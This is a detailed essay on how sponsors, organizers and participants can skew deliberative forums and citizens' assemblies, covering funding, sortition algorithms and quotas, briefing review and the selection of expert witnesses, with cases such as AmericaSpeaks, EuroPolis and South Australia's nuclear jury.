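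In *Can the Market Help the Forum?* (2008), Carolyn Hendriks and Lyn Carson say that competition among consultants can spread skills and encourage new methods. They also see a risk that consultants will bend democratic standards to suit paying clients. Even if no one at a firm favours the client's policy, the firm might accept a narrow remit or a rushed timetable because it would otherwise lose the job to a rival.

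Sponsors can also influence the field by choosing which firms to hire. Suppose five honest organizers habitually frame questions in slightly different ways, and none ever changes a question to please anyone. If sponsors keep rehiring the two whose events tend to go well for the sponsors, those two will have most of the experience and the best references after some years.

Organizers also have a commercial reason to be fair, since a sponsor pays partly for a credible result and a scandal could ruin an organizer. This incentive works best when outsiders can see the bias. The public seldom sees which options were removed from an early draft, although the client always knows whether the result was convenient.

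The sociologist Caroline Lee studied the American participation industry for *Do-It-Yourself Democracy* (2015) and found many practitioners sincerely committed to democracy. But she argues that clients often hire them to manage anger over cuts or reorganisations, and that the resulting events encourage people to share sacrifices instead of challenging the decision that made the sacrifices necessary. A budget forum with a fixed savings target fits this description fairly well, even if everyone involved is scrupulous.

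AmericaSpeaks had a good reputation and had run more than 100 of its town meetings, in all 50 states, but it closed in 2014. Levine, a member of its board, writes in *reflections on AmericaSpeaks on its last day* that those who care most about open-ended, nonpartisan deliberation have little money to fund it. If that is right, organizers will often depend on sponsors who care more about the subject than about the method.

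### Funding safeguards

An independent organizer is the usual protection against sponsor influence, but a legally independent firm can still depend on the sponsor for its next contract. The current contract can help by guaranteeing full payment whatever the result, giving the organizer the final say on process and requiring publication of all results, but the sponsor could still decline to hire the firm again. Contracts covering several events, or a separate body that assigns organizers to sponsors, would reduce that risk.

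Mixed funding is supposed to stop any one sponsor from dominating. A defence of the budget forums on the political science site Good Authority argued that MacArthur and Kellogg would have had no reason to pay for a Peterson push-poll, a survey designed to sway its respondents. This is a fair point about deliberate manipulation, but all three foundations paid for forums on the same question, and Good Authority's *Final thoughts on the America Speaks forums* replied that it was still unclear whether the materials were biased. Mixed funding also did little to reassure opponents. Karpowitz and Raphael observe that many of them failed to mention MacArthur and Kellogg.

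Evaluators need independence too. MacArthur paid for part of the event and for its evaluation by Esterling and colleagues, one of whom, Fung, publicly defended the forums. The evaluators disclosed the grant and published results that critics can use, such as the shift on Social Security and Medicare, but an evaluator with no connection to the funders would have been more convincing.

Disclosure worked better, at least in this case. AmericaSpeaks put its guidebook online before the event, so Baker could identify specific omissions and readers could check his complaints, but five days was too little time to correct anything. In Texas, people with opposing interests reviewed the materials before customers saw them and could change the text.

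Keeping the sponsor away from the materials is sensible, but the sponsor may already have chosen the subject by then. No studies seem to compare similar events with and without any of these protections. AmericaSpeaks could have run part of such a comparison cheaply by giving half of its randomly seated tables the official guidebook and the other half a version edited by Baker. If both halves had voted alike, that would have been much better evidence against the charge of propaganda than a list of funders. It would not have tested the effect of choosing the subject, because both halves would still have spent the day on the deficit rather than unemployment.

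## Selecting the participants

Anyone could sign up for the AmericaSpeaks budget forums, so campaigners on either side could try to fill the room. A lottery should prevent that. But unlike a court selecting jurors, organizers can't compel people to attend. They draw members from those willing to come, who rarely resemble the population. Organizers correct for this with quotas, and their choice of which traits get a quota can considerably change the balance of opinion in the room, even if the lottery isn't rigged.

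### Invitations, volunteers and quotas

The organizer invites people at random, and those who accept form the pool. Each volunteer reports their demographic traits and sometimes an opinion on the issue. A selection algorithm then picks the panel from the pool at random, within quotas that set a minimum and maximum number of members with each trait. For example, a panel of 40 might need 19 to 21 women.

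Most people invited to a citizens' assembly decline. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) puts typical response rates at 2 to 5 per cent. The Living Library's *Citizen assemblies and the challenges of democratic equality* gives an average of 15 per cent, but about 4 per cent for the larger and more demanding assemblies. Graduates are more likely than others to accept.

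Organizers can correct some of the skew when they send the invitations. Climate Assembly UK sent a fifth of its 30,000 letters to the lowest-income postcodes. In Germany, where municipalities hold the address registers, organizers must also decide which towns to contact and how many letters to send in each. *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) offers algorithms for this and tests them on data from the national assembly on nutrition.

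### What a quota does to people's chances

Suppose 200 people volunteer for a panel of 50, and 20 of them are skeptical of the proposal. With no quota on attitude, each volunteer has a 25 per cent chance of a seat, and the panel will have 5 skeptics on average. If skeptics make up 30 per cent of the population and the organizer sets a quota to match, the panel will have 15 skeptics. Each skeptical volunteer then has a 75 per cent chance of a seat (15 out of 20), and each of the others has about a 19 per cent chance (35 out of 180).

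The organizer has tripled the number of skeptics, from 5 to 15, by adding one quota. With seven people at a table, 5 skeptics would leave at least two tables without any, while 15 would be enough for two at every table. If a recommendation needs 75 per cent support, the lower end of DemocracyNext's threshold, 15 skeptics voting together could block it, but 5 could not.

Whenever the pool is skewed, quotas conflict with giving every volunteer an equal chance of selection. The volunteers' chances must add up to the number of seats, so raising one group's chances lowers another's. Quotas also can't be met if too few people from a group volunteer. If skeptics were 45 per cent of this population, a proportional panel would need 22 or 23 of them, and the pool has only 20.

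An organizer who liked the proposal could leave attitude out of the quotas and cite the principle of equal chances, while one who disliked it could include attitude and cite the principle of representation. Both would be following accepted practice, but their panels would be very different. The choice of quotas therefore fails the substitution test unless something other than the organizer's own views determines it.

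### From the greedy method to LEXIMIN

If the quotas cover only one trait, the organizer can hold a separate draw for each group. Real panels usually have quotas on four to eight traits, and each person counts towards all of them, so it is hard to find any panel that meets every quota.

The older algorithms were greedy, meaning they filled the seats one at a time, each time choosing at random among the volunteers who seemed unlikely to make a quota impossible to meet later. This usually produced a valid panel, but nobody had worked out each volunteer's chance of selection. Flanigan and colleagues estimated those chances by running one such algorithm, LEGACY, 10,000 times on each of ten real pools. The Sortition Foundation, a British organisation that recruits panels, had used LEGACY until then.

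In nine of the ten pools, some volunteers had almost no chance of selection. They tended to have many traits that were overrepresented in the pool, as would a hypothetical graduate from an age group and a district that had both volunteered in large numbers. Such people can't make up for this by volunteering more often, because the average chance of selection was typically more than 100 times the lowest. The public accepts 2 to 5 per cent of invitations, so even people who accepted every invitation would volunteer only 20 to 50 times as often.

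The replacement, LEXIMIN, works with whole panels instead of single seats:

1. It starts with a few valid panels and calculates the lottery among them that makes the lowest individual chance as high as possible.
2. It searches for another valid panel that would improve this lottery the most, and adds it.
3. It repeats this until no further panel would help, and then raises the second-lowest chance in the same way, and so on.
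4. It draws one panel from the finished lottery.

The table shows six of the ten pools. The LEGACY figures are upper bounds, so the true chances may be lower still.

| Organizer of the panel | Volunteers | Seats | Average chance | Lowest chance, LEGACY | Lowest chance, LEXIMIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sortition Foundation (largest pool) | 1,727 | 110 | 6.4% | 0.03% | 2.6% |
| Sortition Foundation (smallest pool) | 161 | 44 | 27.3% | 0.15% | 8.6% |
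| Center for Climate Assemblies | 825 | 75 | 9.1% | 0.03% | 2.4% |
| Healthy Democracy | 239 | 30 | 12.6% | 0.09% | 5.1% |
| Nexus | 342 | 170 | 49.7% | 2.24% | 32.5% |
| MASS LBP | 70 | 24 | 34.3% | 14.9% | 20.0% |

LEXIMIN improved the chances of many volunteers. In the median pool, 46 per cent of volunteers had a lower chance of being selected under LEGACY than the lowest chance anyone had under LEXIMIN.

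It is less clear that the new algorithm changes what a panel concludes. For one of the pools, Flanigan and colleagues found that the algorithms were about equally accurate in representing groups defined by a combination of traits, such as young women. LEXIMIN is much fairer to individual volunteers, but the quotas probably affect the balance of opinion more than the choice of algorithm does.

### Volunteers who misreport their traits

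A quota on opinion gives people a reason to lie about their views. In the example above, a supporter of the proposal who claims to be a skeptic raises their chance of a seat from 19 to 71 per cent (15 seats among 21 claimed skeptics). If ten supporters did this, on average a third of the seats meant for skeptics would go to supporters.

*Manipulation-Robust Selection of Citizens’ Assemblies* (Flanigan, Liang and colleagues, 2023) shows that no algorithm can remove this incentive while correcting a skewed pool, because the correction requires unequal chances. Some algorithms, including LEXIMIN, make the incentive worse. LEXIMIN raises the lowest chances of selection without limiting the highest. If a volunteer claims a rare combination of traits that would balance a panel containing the least likely people, the algorithm may put that volunteer on every panel. In tests on real pools, claiming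 the most underrepresented answer for each trait was often enough, and this takes no knowledge of the algorithm. The tests used a slightly looser form of quota than most organizers use, but the researchers expect similar results with the usual kind.

An algorithm that only keeps the highest chance low has the opposite fault, since it often leaves some volunteers with no chance at all. Baharav and Flanigan (2024), in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, propose a compromise called Goldilocks, which minimises

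highest chance ÷ average chance + average chance ÷ lowest chance.

The first term grows if anyone's chance of selection is too high, and the second grows if anyone's is too low. On seven of nine real panels, Goldilocks came within 10 per cent of the best achievable figure for both the highest and the lowest chance. This is a little less impressive than it sounds, because on four of the nine panels the quotas guaranteed at least one volunteer a seat under any algorithm.

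A larger pool also weakens the incentive to lie. With 400 volunteers and 40 skeptics, the same lie would raise a supporter's chance from about 10 to 37 per cent, roughly half the gain in the smaller pool. Flanigan, Liang and colleagues also suggest dropping quotas on the traits where volunteers differ most from the public. But those quotas correct the largest distortions, and in the example the skeptics would lose ten seats without the attitude quota.

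Nobody seems to have counted how often people lie about themselves. Organizers told Baharav and Flanigan that people who lie usually act alone and tend to say they belong to a more marginalised group, especially where this is hard to check.

### Dropouts and replacements

A panel selected to meet every quota may no longer do so when the assembly begins, because some members drop out. *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (Assos, Baharav and colleagues, 2025) reports data collected on 25 American and Canadian assemblies. Young people, indigenous people, racial minorities, people without stable housing and those with the least education dropped out at higher rates than others.

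When panel members drop out, it is too late to recruit anyone new, so organizers keep alternates in reserve. Some select a complete second panel with the same quotas, and others add extra people from groups they expect to lose. Assos and colleagues estimate each member's risk of dropping out from past assemblies, simulate many possible sets of dropouts, and choose the alternates who would best restore the quotas on average. In simulations where the risks were known, a reserve half the size of the panel did as well as keeping the whole pool on standby. When they tested the method on actual dropouts from three American assemblies, a version that treated everyone as equally likely to leave did best in two, so the risk estimates still need better data.

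This method reduces fairness because it looks for the single best set of alternates instead of drawing them by lottery. Gambhir, Flanigan and Roth (2025), in *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition*, confirm that it often makes particular volunteers certain to be selected. Their alternative picks a panel that should stay representative after people leave, and lets the organizer set a minimum and maximum chance of selection for each volunteer. The closer these limits are to each other, the worse the remaining panel fits the quotas.

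Permanent assemblies, which replace their whole panel from time to time, can spread representation over several rounds. The algorithms in *Temporal Panel Selection in Ongoing Citizens' Assemblies* (2026) give everyone an equal chance of selection over the whole series. The paper's strictest standard is that, at every stage, all the panels so far should together represent the population.

### The dispute over attitude quotas

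Most organizers set quotas for age, gender, education and place of residence. Adding a quota for opinions on the issue is more controversial.

The case for selecting participants by opinion as well as demographics is that people with different opinions volunteer at different rates, even within the same age group or district. Flanigan, Gölz and Procaccia (2023), in *Mini-Public Selection*, imagine a climate assembly of 100 where 18 per cent of the public, but only 5 per cent of the pool, are "not very concerned" about climate change. A simple lottery from that pool would seat about 5 of them instead of 18. The skew can also go against a proposal, and some people claimed that opponents were more likely to join South Australia's nuclear jury. Boulianne, in *Beyond the Usual Suspects*, argues that if deliberative exercises are to replace consultations dominated by elites, we should judge them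 on the diversity of their members' attitudes as well as their demographics.

Climate Assembly UK used an attitude quota, and a commenter on the blog post *Two views on Climate Assembly UK* (2020) called this "entirely wrong". The commenter argued that survey answers about climate change are superficial opinions, which partly reflect what the media and campaign groups have been saying, and that the quota builds them into the assembly. The commenter wanted organizers to use only objective differences of interest, such as those between landlords and tenants. These are easier to verify, but on a subject like assisted dying, people's views don't follow from anything an organizer could look up.

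The choice of survey question is a more serious difficulty. An organizer can take the share of women from a census, but the share of skeptics depends on the question used. Far more people may doubt a particular carbon tax than doubt that the climate is changing, so a quota based on views of the tax would select a different group from one based on belief in climate change. An organizer could also fill a quota for skeptics entirely with people who are only mildly skeptical.

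Even so, when the pool of volunteers is clearly lopsided, leaving attitude out of the selection is no more neutral than including it. An organizer can make the selection harder to steer by taking the attitude question from an existing survey, choosing one close to the remit and letting people on both sides of the issue approve it. An organizer who decides against a quota can still ask volunteers for their opinion and publish the results, so that everyone knows the panel had 5 skeptics and not 15.

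### Making the selection open to checks

Organizers should publish their quotas before they send the invitations, because once they have seen the pool, they know which camp each possible quota would help. If they later publish the pool's make-up, outsiders can work out how much the quotas changed each group's chances of selection. Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues did not make their data public because full records could identify people, but totals for each trait would be enough for most purposes.

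Open code lets others check the algorithm, and LEXIMIN is available in an open-source tool and on a free website, Panelot. But the software can influence the result even when the quotas are fixed. *Maximally Random Sortition* (de Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) points out that many different lotteries produce the same selection probability for each individual, and that details of the program determine which lottery it uses. Algorithms like LEXIMIN also draw from only a few of the possible panels, so one volunteer's selection can depend heavily on another's.

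Their own algorithm, MaxEntropy, gives every valid panel the same probability. The result is the same as drawing 50 names from a hat and redrawing all of them until they meet every quota, but doing that directly would take far too long. MaxEntropy worked on 78 of 86 real selection problems and failed only where there were unusually many quotas. In its basic form, it makes individual chances of selection less equal than LEXIMIN does, though more equal than LEGACY does. Its advantage is that the organizer can adjust only the quotas.

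The draw can take place in public. For a Michigan panel in 2020, the organizer prepared 1,000 valid panels, numbered 000 to 999, and lottery machines picked the three digits. Volunteers could look up how many of the panels they were on and work out their chance of selection, which was 8 per cent for someone on 80 panels. Flanigan, Kehne and Procaccia found in *Fair Sortition Made Transparent* that converting LEXIMIN's lottery into this form caused almost no loss of fairness on 11 real pools. A public draw shows that nobody picked the winning panel, but not that the quotas were reasonable, because all 1,000 panels satisfy the same quotas.

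These checks also begin only after the pool has been formed. In 2017–2018 an employee recruited seven members of the Irish Citizens' Assembly through personal connections, and opponents of the assembly's recommendations used this to question whether it was biased. A public draw from a fixed pool would have made that harder, but a recruiter could still add friends to the pool beforehand. To catch this, an independent auditor would have to compare the volunteers' names with the list of people sent invitations.

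## Writing the briefing and reviewing its balance

An organizer can use the briefing to steer even a perfectly representative panel. Many members know little about the subject beforehand, so whoever writes the briefing largely decides which proposals and arguments they start from. The usual safeguard is a balance review by the advisory board.

### How a deliberative poll prepares its briefing

Fishkin wants the briefing to present the strongest evidence-based arguments for and against specific proposals. A balanced advisory board should vet the proposals as well as the arguments, and a video version should help members who read with difficulty. No text can cover every question, so the small groups also ask competing experts their own questions.

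A 2015 deliberative poll in Tanzania on what to do with newly discovered natural gas followed these steps closely. Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues (2020) recount in *Deliberative Democracy and the Resource Curse* that they and a Tanzanian think tank first convened experts and political leaders, who drew up six broad policy questions over several rounds of discussion. The briefing was a half-hour video. Researchers, industry representatives, civil society leaders, government agencies and politicians from all three major parties commented on and approved the script. Before the event, Sandefur and colleagues also registered the survey questions and their method of combining the answers, which made it harder to drop inconvenient questions later.

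Fishkin does not say who should write the first draft, who should appoint the board, or whether one member can block a text that the others accept. Suppose two of a board's nine members oppose a proposal. Under majority rule, the organizer can ignore their objections to the briefing and still list them as reviewers in the final report. If every member has a veto, the two opponents can insist on changes, but a supporter can also insist on deleting an awkward fact.

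Political balance on the board may also not be enough, because members from both parties can share the enthusiasms of one profession. A panel of liberal and conservative political scientists compiled the proposals for a deliberative poll on reforming American democracy. Democracy Journal's *Can We Deliberate, Please?* questions whether political scientists are the final authority, and notes that they in particular had long favoured ideas such as ranked-choice voting.

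The survey questions need similar scrutiny. Fishkin's criteria do not require the board to review them, though the advisory groups in Texas did review theirs. One question in Tanzania contrasted using the gas for cheap electricity with making people pay the full price for energy "to collect as much money as possible". A supporter of the second option might have mentioned the schools and clinics the money could pay for.

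### What counts as balance

Balance can mean equal space for each side, space in proportion to the evidence, or a text that every side accepts. Fishkin's example of a good briefing shows how these can conflict. The physicist Saul Perlmutter had a class at Berkeley deliberate on gene drives, genetic changes designed to spread through a wild population. Scientists could use them to eliminate disease-carrying mosquitoes, which by some estimates kill more than 700,000 people a year. The arguments against are mostly about risk. Other animals would lose a source of food, modified insects could cross into countries that never agreed to their release, and there could be unforeseen effects.

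An author who gives each side one page doesn't have to judge the evidence, but this works badly when one side is wrong, as in a briefing on whether humans are warming the climate. Giving space in proportion to the evidence fixes that problem. In a briefing on gene drives, though, it would favour release, because researchers can count deaths from malaria but can't yet measure the ecological damage. Many people think not knowing the risks is a good reason to wait.

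A text that every side accepts does not depend on the organizer's judgment of the evidence, but the organizer still has to decide who counts as a side. Neighbouring countries have an obvious interest in the release of mosquitoes, and so do people who think it wrong to eliminate any species, whatever the benefits. The more sides there are, the more likely one will refuse to approve any text.

A reasonable compromise is to follow the evidence on factual claims, give similar space to the main arguments about values, and state which risks are unknown. Reviewers will still disagree about which claims are factual, but they can argue about particular sentences rather than the fairness of the whole text.

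### Reading compared with discussing

Organizers send out the briefing before the event, so some members may change their minds before they meet anyone. Fishkin and Luskin (2007), in *Deliberative polling*, describe giving members questionnaires at the first interview, on arrival and at the end. Comparing the first with the third gives the effect of the whole process, while comparing the second with the third gives the effect of the event alone. But some questions appear for the first time on arrival, after members have received the briefing, so the questionnaires can't measure any change in those answers that came from reading it.

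An experiment around New Haven, Connecticut, separated the two stages more precisely. In March 2002, 132 residents deliberated on the future of the local airport and on whether towns should share the property tax from new businesses. Everyone received a briefing on both subjects. Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues (2010), in *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, randomly assigned eight of the sixteen small groups to start with the airport and the other eight to start with tax sharing. They surveyed the residents again after the first session, when all of them had been able to read about tax sharing but only half had discussed it and questioned experts on it.

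The researchers scored opinions on tax sharing from −1, for keeping all revenue local, to 1, for voluntary or state-encouraged sharing. Members who had discussed it moved by 0.31 towards sharing. The others did not move (−0.01) until they had discussed it too, and then they shifted by 0.32. On the airport, both halves had become less keen on expansion by the middle survey, and the difference between them (0.17 against 0.09) could easily be due to chance. Farrar and colleagues think familiarity explains the contrast between the two topics. In the previous year the main local newspaper had run 74 articles on the airport and mentioned revenue sharing only seven times, so people probably had more to say about the airport to friends and family before the event.

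The Tanzanian researchers had a control group, so they could test the briefing on its own. They surveyed about 2,000 adults, showed the video to 702 of them at random, and invited a random 401 of these viewers to a two-day event, which 370 attended. In telephone interviews some weeks later, people who had only seen the video knew slightly more about the gas (by 0.13 standard deviations), but their opinions had not measurably changed on any of the five policy scales. The event increased support for selling the gas abroad and for spending the money on social services, and reduced support for paying it out to households, by about 0.3 standard deviations each. It did not affect the widespread preference for spending the money over saving it.

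On one of these questions, the International Growth Centre's *Can deliberative democracy cure Tanzania's resource curse?* reports that 62 per cent of the control group favoured selling gas for revenue over subsidising electricity, compared with 65 per cent of those who saw only the video and 76 per cent of those who also deliberated. Sandefur and colleagues attribute the difference to deliberation itself. This goes a little too far, because the two-day event included sessions with experts, so participants also received much more information than a half-hour video could provide.

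EuroPolis, a deliberative poll held near Brussels shortly before the 2009 European elections, seems at first to contradict these results. *The Effects of Deliberative Polling in an EU-wide Experiment* (Sanders, 2012) compared 348 EU citizens who discussed immigration and climate change for three days with 729 who did not attend. The table shows average scores on scales from 0 to 10.

| Measure | April | On arrival | End of event | August | Control group, April / August |
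|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable to immigration | 5.47 | 5.56 | 5.64 | 5.79 | 5.08 / 5.10 |
| Immigration is a serious problem | 5.35 | 6.12 | 6.57 | 5.97 | 5.60 / 5.61 |
| Climate before economic growth | 5.87 | 6.29 | 6.65 | 6.32 | 5.56 / 5.80 |
| Climate change is a serious problem | 7.53 | 7.94 | 8.31 | 8.26 | 7.49 / 7.62 |

On every measure, more than half of the change seen by the end of the event had happened before the members arrived. The briefing may have caused some of this early change, but both subjects were already familiar, like the New Haven airport, and members had time to talk about them at home. Nobody interviewed the control group in May, so it is also unclear how much the election campaign was changing opinion anyway.

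Sanders also found that members who rated the briefing documents as more useful did not change their views more on any of eight attitudes. This is weak evidence against an effect of the documents, since everyone received them and a text can influence people who don't rate it highly. Sanders had no more success with the other explanations for changes in members' views, including gains in knowledge, the quality of discussion and pressure to conform. Of 72 estimated effects, four were statistically significant, about as many as chance alone would produce.

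The two randomized experiments suggest that reading a briefing or watching a video changes few minds on an unfamiliar subject. A slanted briefing could still do a lot of harm, because it also shapes the discussion. Farrar and colleagues explain that moderators try to make sure their groups consider every argument in the briefing. An argument left out of the briefing may never come up.

A briefing can also favour one side even if every statement in it is true. Among the New Haven members who discussed tax sharing first, correct answers to two factual questions about it rose from 24 to 64 per cent. One question was whether the towns with the most valuable property have the highest or lowest tax rates. They have the lowest, which is a good argument for sharing, and an opponent might have chosen a different fact for people to learn.

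None of these experiments gave different members different briefings, so they cannot show how far a slanted text would move a panel. Farrar and colleagues point out a practical obstacle, which is that giving some members a different or worse version of the process leaves fewer to show what the public would think after the best available one. This is a real drawback for a government that has paid for a single poll, but it matters less to a university testing its own method.

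### The Tomorrow's Europe briefing

Members of EuroPolis became greener and more favourable to immigration. They also warmed to the EU, which was not on the agenda but had funded the event. Their average sense of European identity, for example, rose from 7.11 to 7.53, while the control group's hardly changed. After ruling out other explanations, Sanders suspected that the organizers had influenced the members. Academics with liberal views often run these events, and their outlook might affect members even if they try hard to be neutral. Sanders proposes running otherwise identical events with a different ethos, which would be close to a proper substitution test.

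Tomorrow's Europe, an earlier EU-wide poll held in October 2007, produced no such shift towards the EU. This counts somewhat against Sanders's suspicion, but that poll's questions about the EU were less thorough, and it dealt with Turkish membership, which may have made members think about the EU's difficulties.

The briefing for Tomorrow's Europe had gone through the kind of review that Fishkin recommends, with reviewers ranging from Jens-Peter Bonde, a eurosceptic politician, to Andrew Duff, a strongly pro-EU one. Matthews (2007), in *Did the deliberation deliver?*, granted that its arguments were fairly balanced, with three points in favour and three against in each policy area. But he still found serious faults in the briefing, because its 25 pages contained too few facts to judge those arguments by. It lacked statistics to support the opposing views, an account of which countries held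 which position, and details of the EU's current policies.

Matthews also objected to a pie chart of the EU budget. Farm subsidies were the largest single item and probably the most controversial, but they came second on the chart, behind a slice that combined regional policy, research, innovation, employment and energy without separate figures. Farm policy was not up for discussion, so the chart may have done little damage, but it would have misled anyone who relied on it about where the money went.

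The review seems to have worked for the arguments, where Bonde and Duff each had a position to defend. It missed the error in the chart, perhaps because neither was looking for that kind of error. Review by opponents may also have made the text less informative, since two politicians who dispute each other's statistics can most easily agree by leaving them out. A board therefore also needs someone neutral to check facts and figures.

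Matthews doubted that the members had learned enough. After a weekend of discussion, one group still used its question in the final session to ask what the European Parliament does. He was writing before the results came out, and one question is weak evidence of what all the members knew. But a panel can hear both sides equally and still not know enough to choose between them.

### Who appoints the reviewers

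An organizer usually decides who sits on the advisory board and can pick opponents who are mild, busy or easily satisfied. American federal agencies provide a large body of evidence on what happens when institutions appoint their own advisers. The agencies consult more than a thousand committees of outside experts, and a 1972 law requires these committees to be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented".

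Feinstein and Hemel (2020), in *Outside Advisers Inside Agencies*, randomly sampled 2,500 people who had served on such committees between 1997 and 2017. They estimated the politics of 1,081 of them from their donations to candidates and campaign groups. The committees leaned left under Democratic presidents and right under Republican ones. On a scale where most people fall between −2 (very liberal) and 2 (very conservative), the average new appointee was 0.61 points more conservative under George W. Bush than under Barack Obama. That is roughly the distance between Susan Collins, a moderate Republican senator, and Debbie Wasserman Schultz, a former chair of the Democratic National Committee.

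Administrations also seem to call on these advisers more often when they disagree with their own civil servants. Feinstein and Hemel estimate that agencies with liberal civil servants hold about 14 more policy committee meetings a year under a Republican president than under a Democratic one. The average is 24 meetings a year.

The comparison with a deliberative poll is imperfect. More than half of the sample had no donation score, and people who give money to politicians are probably more partisan than those who don't. The study also measures the average lean across all committees, so it can't show how many individual committees had no member with opposing views. And federal committees advise on policy, whereas a deliberative poll's board checks a text that outsiders can read and criticise.

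But in both cases, the people who want the advice choose the advisers, and "balanced" is vague enough to allow almost any choice. Federal committees must at least hold open meetings and keep detailed minutes, while an organizer's board can work in private unless the organizer decides otherwise. Feinstein and Hemel suggest that more specific rules, such as a required balance between the parties, could make the committees more useful to Congress as a check on agencies. For a briefing, the closest equivalent would be to let each side nominate reviewers. The organizer could also publish the reviewers' objections, along with its reasons for rejecting any of them. Both steps would be especially useful when the sponsor has a stake in the answer, as an AI developer would in a briefing about its own models.

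### What members can judge

Organizers often cite participants' evaluations as evidence of balance. In 2021 a national deliberative poll called *America in One Room: Climate and Energy* moved many Republicans towards support for renewable energy. At a webinar about the results, several people asked whether the materials or the experts had manipulated the participants. In answers published by the Stanford Woods Institute, an environmental research centre, the organizers said that experts with different views had vetted the materials and that "the proof is in the evaluations by participants".

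Most of the figures the organizers listed do not measure whether the briefing was balanced. For example, 83 per cent of participants found the briefing valuable for clarifying their own position, but a slanted text can also do that very well. More relevantly, 70 per cent agreed that the online platform had tried to make sure the discussion considered opposing arguments, but that is a rating of the platform, not the briefing. The organizers said they had also asked whether each part of the event was balanced, but their answer on bias did not include those results.

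Even asking members directly whether a briefing was balanced has limits. Members who have read only one briefing can notice loaded language, or that one side gets much more space. Those who already know the subject may notice that an argument they favour is missing. But few members could spot a misleading budget chart or a one-sided choice of studies. Members whom the briefing has persuaded are also likely to consider it fair.

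Differences between groups of members are more informative than the overall average. In the climate poll, 88 per cent of Democrats found the briefing valuable, compared with 80 per cent of Republicans and 75 per cent of independents. The gap was much larger for the sessions with experts, which 87 per cent of Democrats and 67 per cent of Republicans found valuable. This does not prove bias, since people may prefer experts who agree with them. But it gives an organizer a reason to check those sessions for bias, which the average of 77 per cent would not.

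The organizers also reported that all 104 small groups moved in generally the same direction. This makes it unlikely that a few odd groups produced the result. But every group had the same briefing, so, as with the AmericaSpeaks tables, agreement among the groups can't show whether the briefing was slanted.

A better survey would give members something to compare the briefing with. The organizer could ask the strongest critics on each side to write one page on what the briefing left out or got wrong. Members would read these pages after answering the final questionnaire, so the pages couldn't affect the poll's results, and then rate the briefing's balance again. If the rating fell sharply, the first rating was high mostly because members didn't know what the briefing had left out or got wrong.

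## Choosing the expert witnesses

An advisory board can correct a briefing before participants read it, but witnesses decide what to say and answer questions on the spot. In 2013–14 a research project held three citizens' juries on wind farms in Scotland and asked the witnesses to send their slides in advance, but none did. Roberts, Lightbody and colleagues (2020), in *Experts and evidence in deliberation*, interviewed all seven witnesses and compared these juries with nine other projects on energy or the environment. Because organizers have so little control over what witnesses say, they influence testimony mainly by choosing who gives it.

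### Who makes the choice

Roberts and colleagues rank methods of choosing witnesses by how much say the members have. Having the commissioner recommend witnesses is worst, and using an oversight panel is only slightly better. Letting members set the selection criteria or pick from a list of candidates is better still, and letting them name the witnesses themselves is best. The reasoning is that whoever chooses the witnesses largely chooses which parts of the subject come up.

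This ranking is by independence, and the methods at the bottom have other advantages. Organizers and expert panels know the field, so they can notice when nobody on the list understands, say, insurance. Members can miss such gaps, and Roberts and colleagues warn that members might choose witnesses who share their views.

Stakeholders can also choose the witnesses. If each side picks its own, as in a court case, neither can complain that it had a weak advocate. But someone still has to decide what the sides are, and some sides have no organization to speak for them. For a 2014 review of a ballot measure on genetically modified crops in Oregon, the measure's official campaign represented the supporters, but the organizers had to find the opponents. Another proposal is to hear everyone who wants to give evidence. Nobody then has to select the witnesses, but this favours whichever side can send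 more people.

In longer processes, organizers often choose the first witnesses and members choose later ones. The table shows some of the projects that Roberts and colleagues compared.

| Process | Members | Witnesses | Who chose the witnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate summit, England, 2007 | 152 | 5 | Organizers |
| Wind farm juries, Scotland, 2013–14 | 47 in three juries | 5 per jury | Oversight board |
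| Review of crop measure, Oregon, 2014 | 20 | 5 | Supporters' campaign; organizers found opponents |
| Energy inquiry, New South Wales, 2012 | 54 in each of two juries | 6–9 | Organizers, then jurors |
| First nuclear jury, South Australia, 2016 | 50 | 23 | Jurors, from a list of 85 |
| Second nuclear jury, South Australia, 2016 | 350 | 31 | Jurors, from a list of 200 |

Whoever chooses the witnesses is limited to people who agree to come. The Scottish organizers approached 25 people to get seven, and one of the seven was a member of the oversight board, because they could find nobody else. They invited several women, but none could attend. Witnesses received expenses but no fee, which favours people whose employers have an interest in the subject. All three who spoke for wind farms worked for a renewable energy company or a trade body. An AI developer's staff would have a similar advantage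 in a deliberation about its models.

Each Scottish jury also heard a "neutral" witness, whom the organizers asked to explain the background as a teacher might. The jurors found him helpful but questioned his neutrality, and another witness complained that there was nobody to cross-examine him. This is a weakness of the role, because a neutral witness with a slant faces neither the wariness that jurors have toward a lobbyist nor the opponent who usually speaks after one.

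### The South Australian nuclear waste jury

In 2016 a royal commission, a formal public inquiry, recommended that South Australia store other countries' high-level nuclear waste for profit. It estimated that income would exceed costs by 100 billion dollars. The state's premier, Jay Weatherill, put the idea to two citizens' juries, which the newDemocracy Foundation designed and a local company, DemocracyCo, ran. The first jury, of about 50 people, chose the issues the state should discuss. The second, with 328 members by newDemocracy's count, met for six days over three weekends to decide under what circumstances, if any, the state could pursue the plan.

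A stakeholder group of 12 organizations supplied 160 possible witnesses. Manning (2016), in *Inside the ‘chaos’ and ‘bias’ of the citizens’ jury*, counts five of these organizations as opponents of the plan, including Friends of the Earth, and only a couple as supporters. Manning, a political scientist who appeared as a witness, wanted the state to keep investigating the plan. He reports that jurors took home a booklet of short biographies after the first day. Late on the second day they added 40 names without biographies, and all 200 went up on a wall. Each juror had five red stickers to place next to the names of the witnesses they wanted, and some put all five on one name.

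With so many names, a small group could have a large effect. The jurors had 1,640 stickers, or about eight per name. Suppose 16 jurors, 5 per cent of the total, agreed on the same five names and everyone else spread their stickers evenly. Those five would get about 24 stickers each and the others about eight. This exaggerates the effect, because real jurors would have clustered on well-known names. But jurors told Manning they had seen signs of such tactics.

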